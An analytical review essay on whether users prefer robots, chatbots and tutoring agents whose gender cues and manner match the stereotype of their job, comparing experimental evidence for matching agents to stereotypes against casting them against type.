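# Stereotypical and non-stereotypical agent roles: what users prefer and what designers should do about it

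## What makes an agent's role stereotypical, and how preference is measured

An agent here means software or a robot that its makers present to users as a character, such as a chatbot with a name, a voice assistant, an animated tutor or a robot with a face. Its makers choose its persona, which consists of its name, voice, looks, pronouns and manner (how warm or outgoing it is, for example). Many of these choices lead users to see the agent as male or female. The agent also has a job, and people hold beliefs about who does that job. Since the 1990s researchers have studied whether users prefer an agent whose persona matches those beliefs, and designers disagree about whether to act on the preference.

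Neuteboom and de Graaf (2021), in *Cobbler Stick With Your Reads*, showed 89 people a picture of Pepper, a white humanoid robot about as tall as a child. The robot was either Alexander, with a blue tie, or Alexandra, with a pink scarf. A text of under 70 words described it as doing one of two hospital jobs: studying medical data to give staff an overview of treatment plans, or reading patients' words and body language to offer them emotional support. A role is stereotypical when the job's gender stereotype matches the robot's gender cues, so Alexandra's role is stereotypical when she comforts patients and non-stereotypical when she analyses data. The reverse is true for Alexander. Because the hardware is the same throughout, whether a role is stereotypical depends on the combination of persona and job.

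### Gender cues and role stereotypes

A gender cue is any feature that leads users to see an agent as male, female or neither. Perugia and Lisy (2023), in *Robot's Gendering Trouble*, call the designer's use of cues encoding and the user's reading of them decoding, and the gender users decode can differ from the one designers encoded. Neuteboom and de Graaf had 12 people rate the robots beforehand on a nine-point scale from mostly male to mostly female. Alexandra averaged 7.67, while Alexander, despite the male name, averaged 5.56, slightly on the female side of the midpoint. The same problem occurs with voices. Mooshammer and Etzrodt (2022), in *Gender Ambiguity in Voice Based Assistants*, cite research in which some listeners regarded female-voiced assistants as neutral or as something else altogether. This is why researchers use a manipulation check, which tests whether participants saw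 the gender or manner the researchers intended. If a study finds no preference and has no such check, readers can't tell whether users were indifferent to a male nurse or didn't see the nurse as male.

A role stereotype is a shared belief about what kind of person does, or should do, a job. Manzi (2019), in *Are the Processes Underlying Discrimination the Same for Women and Men?*, writes that jobs acquire stereotypes from the gender of most people who do them. People think jobs where women greatly outnumber men, such as dental hygienist and bank teller, call for care and sociability, while jobs where men are the majority, such as civil engineer, call for drive and independence.

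Psychologists call these two groups of traits communion, which covers warmth and care for others, and agency, which covers assertiveness and ability (and is unrelated to "agent" in the sense of a chatbot). Because the traits describe manner as well as gender, a brisk, commanding agent with no gender can still clash with a caring job.

*Gender stereotypes have changed* (Eagly, Nater and colleagues, 2019) combined 16 national US polls from 1946 to 2018, with 30,093 respondents. Over those decades, people came to see women as even more communal relative to men, and more people came to believe that the sexes are equally competent, but men's perceived advantage in agency did not change. *The Multiple Dimensions of Gender Stereotypes* (Hentschel, Heilman and Peus, 2019) split agency into parts. Its 628 American raters judged men and women equally able to get things done, but both male and female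 raters saw women as less assertive. So an experiment that asks only how competent an agent seems is testing the part of the human stereotype that has faded most.

### Why people would stereotype a machine

The usual explanation is called "computers are social actors". Reeves and Nass (1996) held that people's dealings with computers and television are "fundamentally social and natural". Heyselaar (2023) sets out their evolutionary reasoning in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*. For almost all of human history only living creatures, and mostly other humans, gave off rich social signals, and the brain evolved fast, automatic reactions to them. A computer that praises its user sends a similar signal and sets off the same reaction. People can react this way without believing that the computer is a person, and those who do typically deny it.

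*Are Machines Gender Neutral?* (Nass, Moon and Green, 1997) was the founding test of whether people apply gender stereotypes to computers. Forty participants took lessons from a computer with a recorded male or female voice on a stereotypically feminine topic, "love and relationships", and a stereotypically masculine one, "computers and technology". A second computer, with a different voice, then praised the tutor's performance, and participants rated both machines. They found the female-voiced tutor more informative than the male-voiced one about love and relationships, but less informative about technology. They also found praise more convincing in a male voice. Afterwards, every participant said that the voice's gender made no difference and that stereotyping a computer would be ludicrous.

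Only the tutoring result concerns a match between agent and job. The praise result shows an advantage for male voices in the experiment's only evaluating job. Evaluating may be a masculine job, but the experiment had no feminine counterpart to compare it with. The sample of forty people was also small. Jones and Zellou ran a similar experiment with 85 Californian students, current synthetic voices and updated facts, and found no effect of the voice's gender on any rating for either topic.

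The wider account has also been challenged. In one of its first experiments, people rated a computer tutor higher when they entered their ratings on that same computer (5.6 out of 9) than on an identical one in another room (4.5), much as people are more polite when they judge someone face to face. Heyselaar repeated the experiment with 132 people, against 20 in the original comparison, and both groups averaged 5.7. She concludes that the effect may hold only while a technology is new. Her result seriously weakens the claim that such reactions are automatic and permanent. It counts less against the claim about gender, because both versions of the experiment deliberately used a machine without a voice or a face. Participants in 2022 may also have assumed that the two computers shared data, and so been polite to both.

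*One size fits all?* adapted a psychological test of considerate behaviour and found that people were not considerate towards robots in the way they are towards humans, even though robots have faces and bodies. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) adds that the classic experiments mostly involved a single session with a computer following fixed rules, which is very different from using a chatbot that remembers its user. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) treats it as an open question which configurations of a computer make it a social actor again. It is therefore best for researchers to show that people respond socially to the particular agent being tested, rather than assume it.

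### What role congruity theory predicts

If people do carry social habits over to agents, theories about human workers should help predict which pairings of agent and role users will rate lower. The main one is role congruity theory, which Eagly and Karau (2002) proposed in *Role congruity theory of prejudice toward female leaders* to explain why women fare worse as leaders. Because the stereotype of women conflicts with the stereotype of leadership, people see women as less promising candidates and judge the same leadership behaviour less favourably when a woman performs it. Koenig (2007), in *Testing and Extending Role Congruity Theory of Prejudice*, states the principle for any group whose stereotype does not fit a role.

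In theory, a male nanny should face the same disadvantage as a female engineer. Manzi's review found consistent support for this disadvantage among women but mixed results among men. So even if a study finds that users respond less favourably to a female mechanic agent, they may not respond the same way to a male carer agent.

The theory also depends on a distinction between descriptive stereotypes, which are beliefs about what men and women are like, and prescriptive stereotypes, which are beliefs about what they should be like. In *Comparing Prescriptive and Descriptive Gender Stereotypes About Children, Adults, and the Elderly*, Koenig (2018) found that her American participants thought women should be communal and avoid dominance, and that men should be agentic and avoid seeming weak or emotional. Descriptive stereotypes lead people to expect poor performance, and breaking one tends to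 cause surprise. Breaking a prescriptive stereotype causes anger. For example, a woman who acts dominant can lose a job offer because people dislike her, even when they consider her competent.

Descriptive and prescriptive stereotypes predict different reactions to agents. If users hold only descriptive stereotypes about a female-voiced security guard, they should doubt its ability, but a good performance might remove that doubt. If they also feel that a female voice should not give orders, they may consider the agent competent and still not want it. It is much less certain that people apply such prescriptions to machines than that they apply them to women, and researchers can test this only by measuring liking and perceived competence separately.

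### The crossed experiment and the match effect

The standard experiment crosses the agent's gender with the stereotype of its task. Two genders and two tasks give four versions, and everything else stays the same. Researchers may show each participant a single version or several, and they compare the average ratings. The match effect is the gain in ratings or use when the same agent design is in a stereotypical role rather than a non-stereotypical one. In the crossed experiment it appears as an interaction, a difference between two differences:

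**Match effect = (female agent − male agent, on the feminine task) − (female agent − male agent, on the masculine task)**

The ratings below are invented, on a seven-point scale, to show what the formula picks out.

| Invented case | Female agent, feminine task | Male agent, feminine task | Female agent, masculine task | Male agent, masculine task | Match effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users care only about fit | 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 1.0 − (−1.0) = 2.0 |
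| Users like female agents more everywhere | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.0 − 1.0 = 0 |
| Both at once | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.5 − 0 = 1.5 |

In the second case, the female agent scores higher on both the feminine and the masculine task, so users have a general preference for female agents. A researcher who tested only the feminine task would see her lead by a full point and might attribute it to the stereotype. In the third case, the match effect is large, but the two agents tie on the masculine task, so designers would gain nothing by switching to a male voice there.

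Rearranged, the formula adds the female agent's gain from doing the feminine task to the male agent's gain from doing the masculine one. The average gain per agent is half the total, so it is one point in the first case, not two. The experiment needs both agents because people often prefer one task whoever does it, and that preference cancels out only when both agents do both tasks. Neuteboom and de Graaf's participants, for example, mostly thought robots were better at analysing data than at giving emotional support. They rated Alexandra 0.83 points more competent at data analysis, which on its own would look like a reward for defying the stereotype, but they also rated Alexander 0.37 points higher at it.

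Some studies provide only part of the formula. Baxter, McDonnell and McLoughlin (2018), in *Impact of Chatbot Gender on User's Stereotypical Perception and Satisfaction*, gave 60 people chatbots for banking, which they treated as a neutral subject, and for car mechanics. On a five-point satisfaction scale, the female bot scored 0.15 higher than the male bot in banking and 0.49 lower in mechanics, a shift of 0.64 in the direction of the stereotype. The interaction between bot gender and subject was statistically significant across the male, female and non-gendered bots together. The study had no feminine task, so it could not show whether satisfaction with a male bot would drop similarly in one.

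### What the ratings measure

"Users prefer" can refer to quite different findings. Neuteboom and de Graaf used six scales, and a separate match effect can be calculated for each from their published averages. The last column is the probability of seeing an interaction at least this large if there were no real interaction.

| Scale (1 to 7) | Alexandra minus Alexander, emotional support | Alexandra minus Alexander, data analysis | Match effect | p |
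|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in its capacity | −0.24 | −0.19 | −0.05 | .885 |
| Trust in its morality | −0.20 | −0.25 | +0.05 | .748 |
| Warmth | −0.29 | −0.30 | +0.01 | .990 |
| Competence | −0.41 | +0.05 | −0.46 | .311 |
| Human uniqueness (higher thought, unlike an animal) | −0.46 | −0.34 | −0.12 | .812 |
| Human nature (feeling, unlike an object) | +0.51 | −0.33 | +0.84 | .055 |

None of the six results is significant at the usual .05 level. The experiment was a weak test, with about 22 people per version and an Alexander who did not look very male. Still, reporting only the last row would suggest that robots seem colder in non-stereotypical jobs, while reporting only competence would hint at the opposite effect.

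Above all, studies need to measure liking and perceived competence separately. Jones and Zellou cite an experiment by Ernst and Herm-Stapelberg (2020) in which users found a female-voiced assistant more likable but less competent than a male-voiced one. A single "overall evaluation" score could have hidden both results. Trust also needs separate measures, because confidence that a robot will do the job properly is different from confidence that it is sincere.

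Ratings of an agent's suitability for a task are harder to interpret as preferences. A participant asked whether a female robot suits guard duty can answer from general knowledge of who usually works as a guard, without caring who does the job. High suitability ratings for stereotypical agents may therefore show only that people know the stereotype. Baxter and colleagues' trait ratings, which recorded how assertive or friendly each bot seemed, have a similar limitation. They show that users applied a stereotype, but not that users preferred agents that fit it.

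Intention to use an agent is closer to what a designer wants to know, but it is a prediction, which people often make after a few minutes with a picture or a short script. Behaviour covers which agent people choose, whether they follow its advice, and how well they work with it. Jones and Zellou included a small behavioural measure, a test of which facts students remembered, and the tutor's gender made no difference to the results.

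Nearly all of this work concerns gender, although people also hold role stereotypes about accent, age and ethnicity. Jones and Zellou's results suggest that neglecting these other traits is a mistake. The students who were indifferent to the tutor's gender rated voices with a Castilian Spanish accent as less competent, less knowledgeable and less helpful than native American English ones, though they remembered the facts about equally well. The accent lowered ratings of knowledge more for love and relationships than for technology. The study used only one foreign accent, so it cannot show whether another would have helped a tutor on one subject and hurt it on the other.

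## The case for matching the agent to the stereotype of its task

The case for matching starts from the fact that people often don't know what a new kind of machine can do or how to treat it. Hardly anyone has dealt with a robot guard, but most people know roughly what human guards do, when to follow their instructions and what to report to them. If the robot looks and sounds like their idea of a guard, they can use that knowledge straight away. *Singing the Body Electric* (2024) describes the general technique as a design metaphor. It ties an unfamiliar system to something familiar, giving users a "schema", or ready-made set of expectations. The folders on a computer screen are an everyday example.

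In *When Stereotypes Meet Robots*, Tay, Park and colleagues (2013) extend the idea to gender. They regard stereotyping as automatic and almost unavoidable, and argue that the information it supplies, "though not entirely accurate", helps people decide how to respond to others. In their account, users first judge whether a robot's gender suits its task, and that judgement affects how useful and acceptable they find the robot.

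Another argument for matching is that it makes robots easier to use and design. Grassini and Guidi (2026) describe how researchers have applied the idea of "perceptual fluency" to service robots. When a robot's gender and personality fit its job, users find its behaviour easier to predict and understand, so interacting with it feels more natural. Designers of a humanoid robot must choose its face, build, voice, name, gestures and temperament, and they can't test every combination, so Tay and colleagues suggest that they focus on gender stereotypes to narrow the options.

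The case for matching requires only that users hold the stereotype, even if it is unfair or untrue of people. A designer who believes that women make equally good guards may still choose a male voice for a security robot, because the robot can't protect a household that won't switch it on. If such robots also worsen how users treat real women, the designer has to weigh that harm against the gain in acceptance.

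### Casting an agent

Zimmerman and colleagues (2005), in *Putting a Face on Embodied Interface Agents*, compare choosing an agent's visual form to "casting". A film director has no time to explain a minor character, so it helps to cast an actor whom the audience will recognise at once as a nurse or a crook. Interface designers are in a similar position, and Zimmerman and colleagues thought designers had too little guidance to choose an agent's looks with confidence. They reviewed existing research and ran their own study of how an agent's form relates to its task and its users' demographics.

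If choosing an agent's face is like casting an actor, the right face depends on the part and the audience, and directors can also cast against type. Zimmerman and colleagues' guidelines cover the choice between human and non-human forms, how to address stereotypes, and when to look for a chance to recast an agent. Under these guidelines, designers should decide how to handle the stereotype, which is a weaker recommendation than always following it.

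Supporters of matching could build on a finding by Forlizzi and colleagues (2007), who studied agents' visual features, their tasks and the social qualities people attributed to them. The study found a clear link between task and form, and people often preferred agents that conformed to the gender stereotype of the task. Forlizzi and colleagues claimed only that people often had this preference, and they described their considerations for designers as "emerging".

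### Experiments with male and female robots

Friederike Eyssel and Frank Hegel (2012), of the University of Bielefeld in Germany, tested how small a gender cue could be and still evoke the stereotype. The *Pacific Standard* magazine article *Sex Stereotypes and the Single Robot* describes the experiment. Thirty male and thirty female students agreed to evaluate "modern technologies of the future" and looked at pictures of two robot heads. The heads were identical except that one had longer hair and slightly curved lips, while the other had shorter hair and straight lips. The students rated each robot on 24 traits, half of them agentic, such as "assertive", and half communal, such as "affectionate", and rated how likely they would be to use it for various jobs.

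Participants saw the short-haired robot as more masculine and thought it better suited to repairing technical devices and guarding a house. They thought the long-haired robot better suited to household chores and caring for children and elderly people. Both robots appeared in both kinds of job, so a general preference for one robot can't explain this pattern.

The experiment is better evidence that a preference exists than that it is strong. The students had no information about what either robot could do, and the robots differed only in their hair and lips, so even a weak association could decide their answers. That association might matter little if the robots also differed in price or reliability.

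Eyssel and Hegel suggested that designers who wanted smooth interaction, with few mistakes and accidents, could use the result to build robots that conform to people's assumptions, while designers with social aims could use it to build robots that challenge those assumptions.

Tay and colleagues' 2013 experiment used a security robot instead of pictures. Forty participants from a Singapore university, with an average age of about 23, each spent a session with it. The robot was called John and had a male synthetic voice for half of them, and was called Joan and had a female one for the rest. Its body, gestures and rate of speech stayed the same. An operator controlled it from behind a one-way mirror.

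Participants watched pictures from four surveillance cameras. When a stranger appeared, the robot raised the alarm and asked whether they wanted to zoom in. Later it told them they had left their belongings in an unlocked room, offered to lock the door remotely, and warned them that an electric kettle was still on. Afterwards they rated the robot on seven-point scales.

| Scale | John | Joan | Difference | p | Share of variation explained by gender |
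|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 5.79 | 5.09 | 0.70 | below .05 | 15% |
| Intention to use | 5.75 | 5.05 | 0.70 | below .05 | 10% |
| Ease of use | 5.48 | 4.97 | 0.51 | .07 | 8% |

These differences are sizeable for a change of name and voice. The gap in usefulness is about 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call a large effect. But with only 20 people per robot, the estimates are rough. Based on the published averages and spreads, the 95% confidence interval for the gap in intention to use runs from almost zero to 1.4 points. Joan also scored about a point above the middle of every scale, so participants liked the female guard less than the male one but did not reject her.

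The gender manipulation worked, but more clearly for John than for Joan. Participants rated John 5.55 for masculinity and 3.10 for femininity, while Joan scored 3.85 and 4.45. The experiment therefore compared a clearly male robot with one that people saw as only slightly feminine. A more obviously female robot might have widened the gap. Participants may also have marked Joan down because they found the robot's gender unclear.

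The bigger limitation is that the experiment had no feminine job, so it measured only half of the match effect. The participants may simply have preferred male robots. Tay and colleagues thought this unlikely because Carpenter and colleagues had found in 2009 that people generally preferred female robots in the home. They reasoned that the security task must therefore have produced John's advantage. The argument is fair, but it relies on a separate study with different robots and participants. Tay and colleagues acknowledged the gap and recommended repeating the experiment with a stereotypically female role.

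*When stereotypes meet robots* (Tay, Jung and Park, 2014) filled that gap by testing a robot in both security and healthcare roles. The study used nonverbal cues to vary the robot's gender and whether its personality was extroverted or introverted. The 164 participants preferred the robot when its gender matched its role, which a general preference for male robots can't explain.

This is the best experiment supporting matching. It tests both roles, it is about four times the size of the earlier one, and its participants judged a robot that was performing the work. Other researchers have not always found the same result. Neuteboom and de Graaf, for example, found no significant match effect.

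### Manner as a separate kind of match

The 2014 experiment also found that people preferred a robot whose personality matched its role. According to Grassini and Guidi, people preferred extroverted robots in healthcare and introverted ones in security. Tay and colleagues reported that matching personality affected users' responses more strongly than matching gender. A designer who could match only one trait would therefore have done better to make a security robot reserved than to give it a male voice, which weakens the experiment as support for giving guards male voices.

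The idea that manner should fit the task is older than this experiment. *Matching Robot Appearance and Behavior to Tasks to Improve Human-Robot Cooperation* (Goetz, Kiesler and Powers, 2003) compared two hypotheses. The positivity hypothesis was that a more cheerful robot would get more cooperation whatever the task, because people respond well to attractive, cheerful and outgoing people. Under the matching hypothesis, a robot's looks and social behaviour should suit the seriousness of the situation, so cheerfulness would sometimes do harm.

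Goetz and colleagues' results favoured matching. In one experiment, people preferred more humanlike robots for more sociable jobs. In two others, people complied more with a robot whose demeanour suited the seriousness of the task. Compliance is a behaviour, so this evidence is harder to dismiss than a rating of suitability. But these two experiments tested demeanour, so they don't show whether a matching gender would have the same effect.

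Researchers disagree about whether manner or gender matters more. In Forgas-Coll and Huertas-Garcia's experiment with 219 participants, a male or female robot with one of two personalities assisted customers. Both gender and personality affected how much people accepted the robot. According to Grassini and Guidi's summary, people accepted a cooperative female robot more than a competitive male one, and gender seemed to matter more than personality, the opposite of the 2014 ranking. But all the tasks were front-office service, so a general preference for female robots could have contributed to the result.

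Grassini and Guidi's own study found that matching a robot's looks to its task had about as much effect as matching its described character. They showed 314 people a picture of a masculine or feminine robot. Some also read that it was decisive and self-confident, some that it was gentle and understanding, and the rest read no description. Participants then rated its suitability for five masculine tasks, such as repairing a bike, and five feminine ones, such as caring for a child. Based on the published averages, the match effect on the seven-point suitability scale is 0.49 for looks and 0.53 for described character. Nearly all of both effects came from the masculine tasks, and neither looks nor description made a significant difference for the feminine ones.

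Whether gender or personality seems to matter more depends partly on how strongly each experiment expresses them. Personality will look more important if a robot has a marked personality and a faintly female voice, while a very feminine body with two lines of character description would make gender look more important. The three studies used different cues and different jobs, so they don't contradict each other as directly as their conclusions suggest. They agree that manner has an effect of its own, which designers can use whatever gender they give the agent.

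### How task and style interact in a chatbot

Abukar, Zhai and Fu (August 2026), in *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking*, tested manner in ordinary text assistants with no deliberate gender cues. They gave 26 people three assistants, all built on GPT-4.1 but with different style instructions. Titan was energetic, warm and proactive, Europa was structured and careful, and Neptune was concise, with little personality. Each participant used a different assistant for each of three tasks, in varying combinations. The tasks were to plan a six-day trip to Turkey, choose a smartphone for £600 to £800, and check claims about a three-day detox diet.

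The clearest result was that the highest-scoring style for trust and delegation, meaning how far participants trusted the assistant and would rely on it, depended on the task (F(2,46) = 3.55, p = .037). This interaction between style and task accounted for about 13% of the variation left after other factors. The averages are below, with an extra row for the mean across tasks.

| Task | Titan (outgoing) | Europa (methodical) | Neptune (neutral) |
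|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 5.62 | 5.03 | 4.50 |
| Smartphone | 4.72 | 4.97 | 5.94 |
| Health | 5.12 | 5.53 | 4.58 |
| Mean | 5.15 | 5.18 | 5.01 |

The assistants have almost the same average score across the three tasks, so a company that looked only at those averages would conclude that style hardly matters. Using the best style for each task would give an average of 5.70, about half a point more than Europa, the best single assistant.

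That half point is probably an overestimate. It comes from choosing the winning styles after seeing the scores, and each average in the table is based on only about nine ratings, so some styles may have won by chance. Abukar and colleagues had predicted that the effect of style would vary with the task, but not which style would do best in each. The same pattern in an overall rating of the interaction fell just short of significance (p = .051). The participants were mostly young men with a background in computing. The study supports testing style separately for each task more than it supports these particular pairings.

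The participants' comments help explain the pattern. One participant planning a trip liked Titan's follow-up questions because they led into the next step. Another, shopping for a phone, complained that Europa "kept asking me questions when I wanted some quick recommendations". In the health task, people asked for research and links they could check. Participants who were more extroverted than conscientious tended to trust Titan more, relative to Europa, than the others did.

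These comments suggest that matching an agent's manner to its task differs from matching its gender. Titan's replies averaged 146 words and Europa's 90, so the participants received noticeably different services. A style may help people complete a task whether or not it fits anyone's picture of a travel agent or a nurse, so part of the benefit of matching manner to a task can be practical and independent of stereotypes. By contrast, changing John's name to Joan did not affect the robot's ability to spot an intruder.

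### Whether manner could replace gender

If most of the benefit comes from an agent's manner, designers could match manner to the task without matching gender. The 2014 experiment offers some support for this. If its two effects add together, a female guard with a reserved manner would lose the smaller benefit, from gender, and keep the larger one, from manner. But on Grassini and Guidi's figures, the designer would keep only about half of the combined gain in suitability, and Forgas-Coll and Huertas-Garcia's results suggest less than half for service work.

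A gentle manner might also clash with a masculine body, or a forceful one with a feminine body. Grassini and Guidi found that such combinations made their robot seem slightly less humanlike, but they found no loss in how much people liked it or would accept its help. However, they asked about help with "study, work or other activities", not about a robot in a particular job. The result is mildly reassuring for designers of a gentle male carer, but it doesn't show that patients would accept him as readily as a gentle female one.

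Removing gender from an agent takes more than leaving out a name and a pink scarf. Because people associate warmth with women and assertiveness with men, they may decide that a warm agent is female even when its designer intended no gender. Grassini and Guidi note that users may also infer an unmarked robot's gender from its occupation or shape. Abukar and colleagues come closest to testing manner alone, but their assistants' names are not entirely neutral, since Neptune is a Roman god and Europa a princess in Greek myth. Each name always went with the same style, and the study does not report checking whether participants thought of any assistant as male or female.

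A more direct test would give both a masculine and a feminine job to each of three agents (male, female and ungendered), and try each agent with a manner that fits the job and one that doesn't. Researchers would need to confirm that participants saw the ungendered agent as ungendered. If a fitting manner raised acceptance equally for all three, designers would have little reason to add gender. On present evidence, a fitting manner alone can probably provide a useful part of the benefit, but nobody has established how much.

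### First impressions and later use

The main objection to this case is that initial acceptance is a limited measure. Eyssel and Hegel's students looked at pictures, and Tay and colleagues' 2013 participants rated a robot after one session. A stereotype is most useful to people who know nothing else about the agent. After a month with a security robot, a household knows whether it detects intruders and how often it raises false alarms, so the robot's voice may matter much less.

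Questionnaires may also exaggerate the effect of an agent's appearance. Yee, Bailenson and Rickertsen (2007) combined studies of interfaces with and without humanlike faces and found significantly larger effects on ratings and interview answers than on behaviour such as task performance and memory. Overall, adding a face explained only about 2.5% of the variation in results. They did not study whether an agent's gender matched its task, so the figure doesn't apply directly here, but a gain in ratings may not mean an equal gain in use.

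A familiar type can also mislead people about what an agent can do. *Singing the Body Electric* cites research in which people expected robots that speak to be better at handling objects, although the two abilities are technically unrelated. A household that sees John as a guard might expect him to stop a burglar, when he can only watch the cameras and lock the door. The more easily people apply what they know about human guards, the more of these false expectations they may have.

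Supporters of matching have a good reply to the first part of the objection. People who turn a robot away at first sight never find out how well it works, so there may be no later use to measure. Many agents also serve each user only once, such as a robot at an airport information desk or a chatbot that handles a single insurance claim, so users judge them almost entirely on first impressions. Those impressions can also last. *Singing the Body Electric* points out that users may keep mistaken ideas of a robot's abilities even after dealing with it. The reply is weaker for an assistant that comes with a phone and that its owner uses every day, because the owner has many chances to revise a first opinion.

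Even if early acceptance is valuable, a gender cue is only one way to get it. The original argument was that a familiar type tells users what the agent does. But Tay and colleagues' 2013 participants already knew that from a briefing before they met the security robot, so John's advantage must have come from something else, perhaps a belief that male guards are more capable. The difference between John and Joan was smallest, and not statistically significant, on the ease-of-use scale. That scale measured whether the interaction was clear and understandable, which is where a familiar type should help most. With 40 participants, this result could be chance, but a sign reading "Security" or one sentence of introduction might inform users as well as a male voice does. To find out, researchers would have to skip the briefing and compare how quickly people worked out the agent's job from the voice,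 the sign or the introduction.

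## The case for casting agents against the stereotype

The argument for casting agents against the stereotype is that agents help to form users' beliefs about jobs, which designers take as given when they match agents to stereotypes. A child who learns about engines from a female-voiced tutor gains an example of a woman's voice paired with mechanical knowledge, rather than another example of a female-voiced machine taking orders. An agent in a non-stereotypical role can therefore broaden users' ideas of who does a job, even if some users like it less at first.

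Hipólito, Winkle and Lie (2023), in *Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, make the most ambitious version of this case. They start from the idea that communities give concepts such as "woman" their meaning through shared practices, and can change it. Designing and using robots is one of those practices, so designers have no neutral option, because copying a stereotype helps to maintain it and breaking it helps to weaken it. The paper therefore treats subverting gender norms as an aim of robot design in its own right.

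The argument gives a reason to think that agents influence beliefs about gender, but it can't establish how much, and one chatbot is a tiny part of anyone's experience of men and women. The case therefore depends on experiments like Song-Nichols and Young's, which tested the idea on 45 children aged six to eight, some of whom watched cartoon female robots in counter-stereotypical jobs.

Supporters also question whether designers should satisfy every preference they find. *Who is responsible?* (2025) cites an experiment by Mahmood and Huang in which men preferred an apologetic voice assistant when its voice was female. A company that acted on this result would give men more apologetic female voices, which could strengthen the expectation behind the preference. *Who is responsible?* warns of such a cycle, in which people transfer their expectations of robots to other people and come to see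 those expectations as normal.

Users may also be poor judges of which agent will help them. The best evidence on this comes from attempts to interest young women in engineering.

### The agents students chose and the agents that helped

In the 2000s Baylor, Plant, Rosenberg-Kima and their colleagues built animated characters to act as social models, figures whose example shows others what they could do themselves. Baylor and Plant (2005), in *Pedagogical agents as social models for engineering*, showed 79 female undergraduates a set of agents that differed only in apparent age, gender, attractiveness and "coolness", and found that the students chose different agents depending on the question they were asked.

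| Question | Agents the students tended to choose |
|---|---|
| Which is most like you? | Female, young, attractive, cool |
| Which would you most like to be like? | Female, young, attractive, cool |
| Which is most like an engineer? | Male, older, uncool |
| Which would you most like to learn about engineering from? | Male, attractive, uncool |

The students wanted to resemble one kind of agent but learn from another. A designer who asked only which agent they wanted to learn from would have built a male engineer and could have justified the choice by citing their preference.

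Each student then spent about 15 minutes with the agent she had chosen as her teacher and heard a persuasive message about engineering. Afterwards, the students' beliefs about maths and science were more positive than at the start of the semester, and more positive than those of women who had not used an agent. Older agents improved beliefs about maths more than younger ones did.

The result therefore differed with the agent's age, although age did not stand out when the students chose a teacher. This supports the general claim that first preferences are an incomplete guide to what helps. It gives little support to the claim that designers should cast against type, because an older agent is closer to the stereotype of an engineer. The comparison between ages is also weak evidence of cause, because the students picked their own agents and those who picked older ones may have been easier to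 persuade.

### The conflict in the 2006 results

In *Interface Agents as Social Models*, Baylor, Rosenberg-Kima and Plant (2006) tested how an agent's age, gender and coolness affected female undergraduates' attitudes to engineering. Students who had interacted with a female agent reported more positive stereotypes of engineers, while those who had interacted with a male agent reported that engineering was more useful and engaging.

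These results conflict for designers. A campaign to improve the image of engineers would use the female agent, while a campaign to convince students that engineering is worth studying would use the male one. Most campaigns are meant to do both, and the experiment doesn't show which attitude matters more when a student chooses her degree.

The two attitudes may depend on different things. Students form their picture of engineers from examples, and a female agent gives them a new one. That engineering is useful is a factual claim, and students may accept it more readily from someone who looks like an engineer, which to the students in 2005 meant a man. The experiment did not test this explanation. If this explanation is right, the male agent's advantage comes from the stereotype the campaign is trying to change, and it might shrink as the campaign succeeds.

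The female agent's advantage is also limited, because a student can come to think better of engineers without seeing engineering as more of a job for women.

Results for self-efficacy, a person's confidence that she can succeed at something, were different again. The agents that worked best were either young and cool, like the students, or old and uncool, like the stereotypical engineer. Supporters of matching can fairly cite this result, since an agent that fitted the job did as much for students' confidence as one that looked like a fellow student.

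Rosenberg-Kima, Baylor and colleagues (2008) reported two further experiments in *Interface Agents as Social Models for Female Students*. The first compared a visible agent with a voice alone. Women who saw the agent rated engineering as more useful, had greater self-efficacy and were more interested in engineering-related fields. The result fits the idea that an agent works as a visible example, although a moving character may simply hold attention better than a voice. Both explanations give reason to doubt that a faceless voice assistant would change attitudes as much as these characters did.

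In the second experiment, the researchers varied the agents' appearance and predicted that young, female, cool agents would influence the women most. Agents similar to the women did tend to be the most effective, but Rosenberg-Kima and colleagues report this advantage for stereotypes and self-efficacy. This supports the 2006 result for female agents and does not contradict the finding that the male agent made engineering seem more useful.

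### Similarity or a broken stereotype

A female engineer agent breaks the stereotype of the job and also resembles the female students who see her. The studies of female undergraduates can't separate these two explanations for an agent's influence, and the researchers' predictions were mostly about similarity. *The influence of computer-based model's race and gender on female students' attitudes* (Rosenberg-Kima, Plant and colleagues, 2010), for example, proposed that agents would influence young Black and White women most when they matched the women in race as well as gender.

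The difference matters to designers because it affects which users an agent can influence. If an agent influences users because it is similar to them, a female engineering agent may help women and do nothing for men, and a male nursing agent may interest only men in nursing. If it influences them because it breaks a stereotype, either agent could change the ideas of everyone who uses it.

In *Changing Middle-School Students' Attitudes and Performance Regarding Engineering with Computer-based Social Models*, Plant, Baylor and colleagues (2009) had both girls and boys work with a female agent, a male agent or none, which partly tests whether an agent's effect depends on sharing the pupil's gender. Compared with no agent, the female agent increased pupils' interest in engineering, their belief in its usefulness, their self-efficacy and their maths performance. It also reduced stereotyping among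 the boys, which similarity of gender can't explain.

This is the most encouraging result for casting against type, partly because the study measured pupils' maths performance as well as their opinions. It also shows that a female agent can make engineering seem useful. But the study compared the female agent with no agent, so it can't show that a female agent does this better than a male one, and the conflict from 2006 remains.

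### A female robot on a masculine task

Reich-Stiebert and Eyssel (2017) measured attitudes to the agent itself, rather than to a field as the engineering studies did. If the case for matching is right, this is where a non-stereotypical role should do worst. They gave a robot a male or female name and voice and had people work with it on a stereotypically male or female learning task. According to Perugia and Lisy, participants who did the male task with the female robot were more willing to have contact with it again than participants whose robot matched its task.

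Perugia and Lisy describe an advantage for a female robot on a male task, the reverse of what Tay and colleagues found with their security and healthcare robots. Surprise might explain it, since a robot that defies expectations may be more interesting to meet again. The setting also differed, and a learner has less reason than a householder to worry that an unfamiliar robot will fail at a crucial moment. The experiment included a manipulation check, so participants are unlikely to have missed the robot's gender. However, to support non-stereotypical roles in general, a male robot on a female task would have to do better too.

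In her doctoral thesis, *Acceptance and Applicability of Educational Robots* (2019), Reich-Stiebert cites the 2017 experiment as evidence that a robot's gender plays a minor role in learning. She also reports that most of the university students she surveyed wanted educational robots to be gender-neutral.

Pfeifer and Lugrin (2018) tested female robots as role models more directly and, according to Perugia and Lisy, found no support for using them to help women learn computer science. The experiment conveyed the robot's gender through a name and a voice, and it had no manipulation check. The effective agents in the engineering studies had a full human appearance, and they argued for the field as well as teaching it. These differences might explain why the results diverged, but nobody has tested them together. A simpler possibility is that female role models have a small effect.

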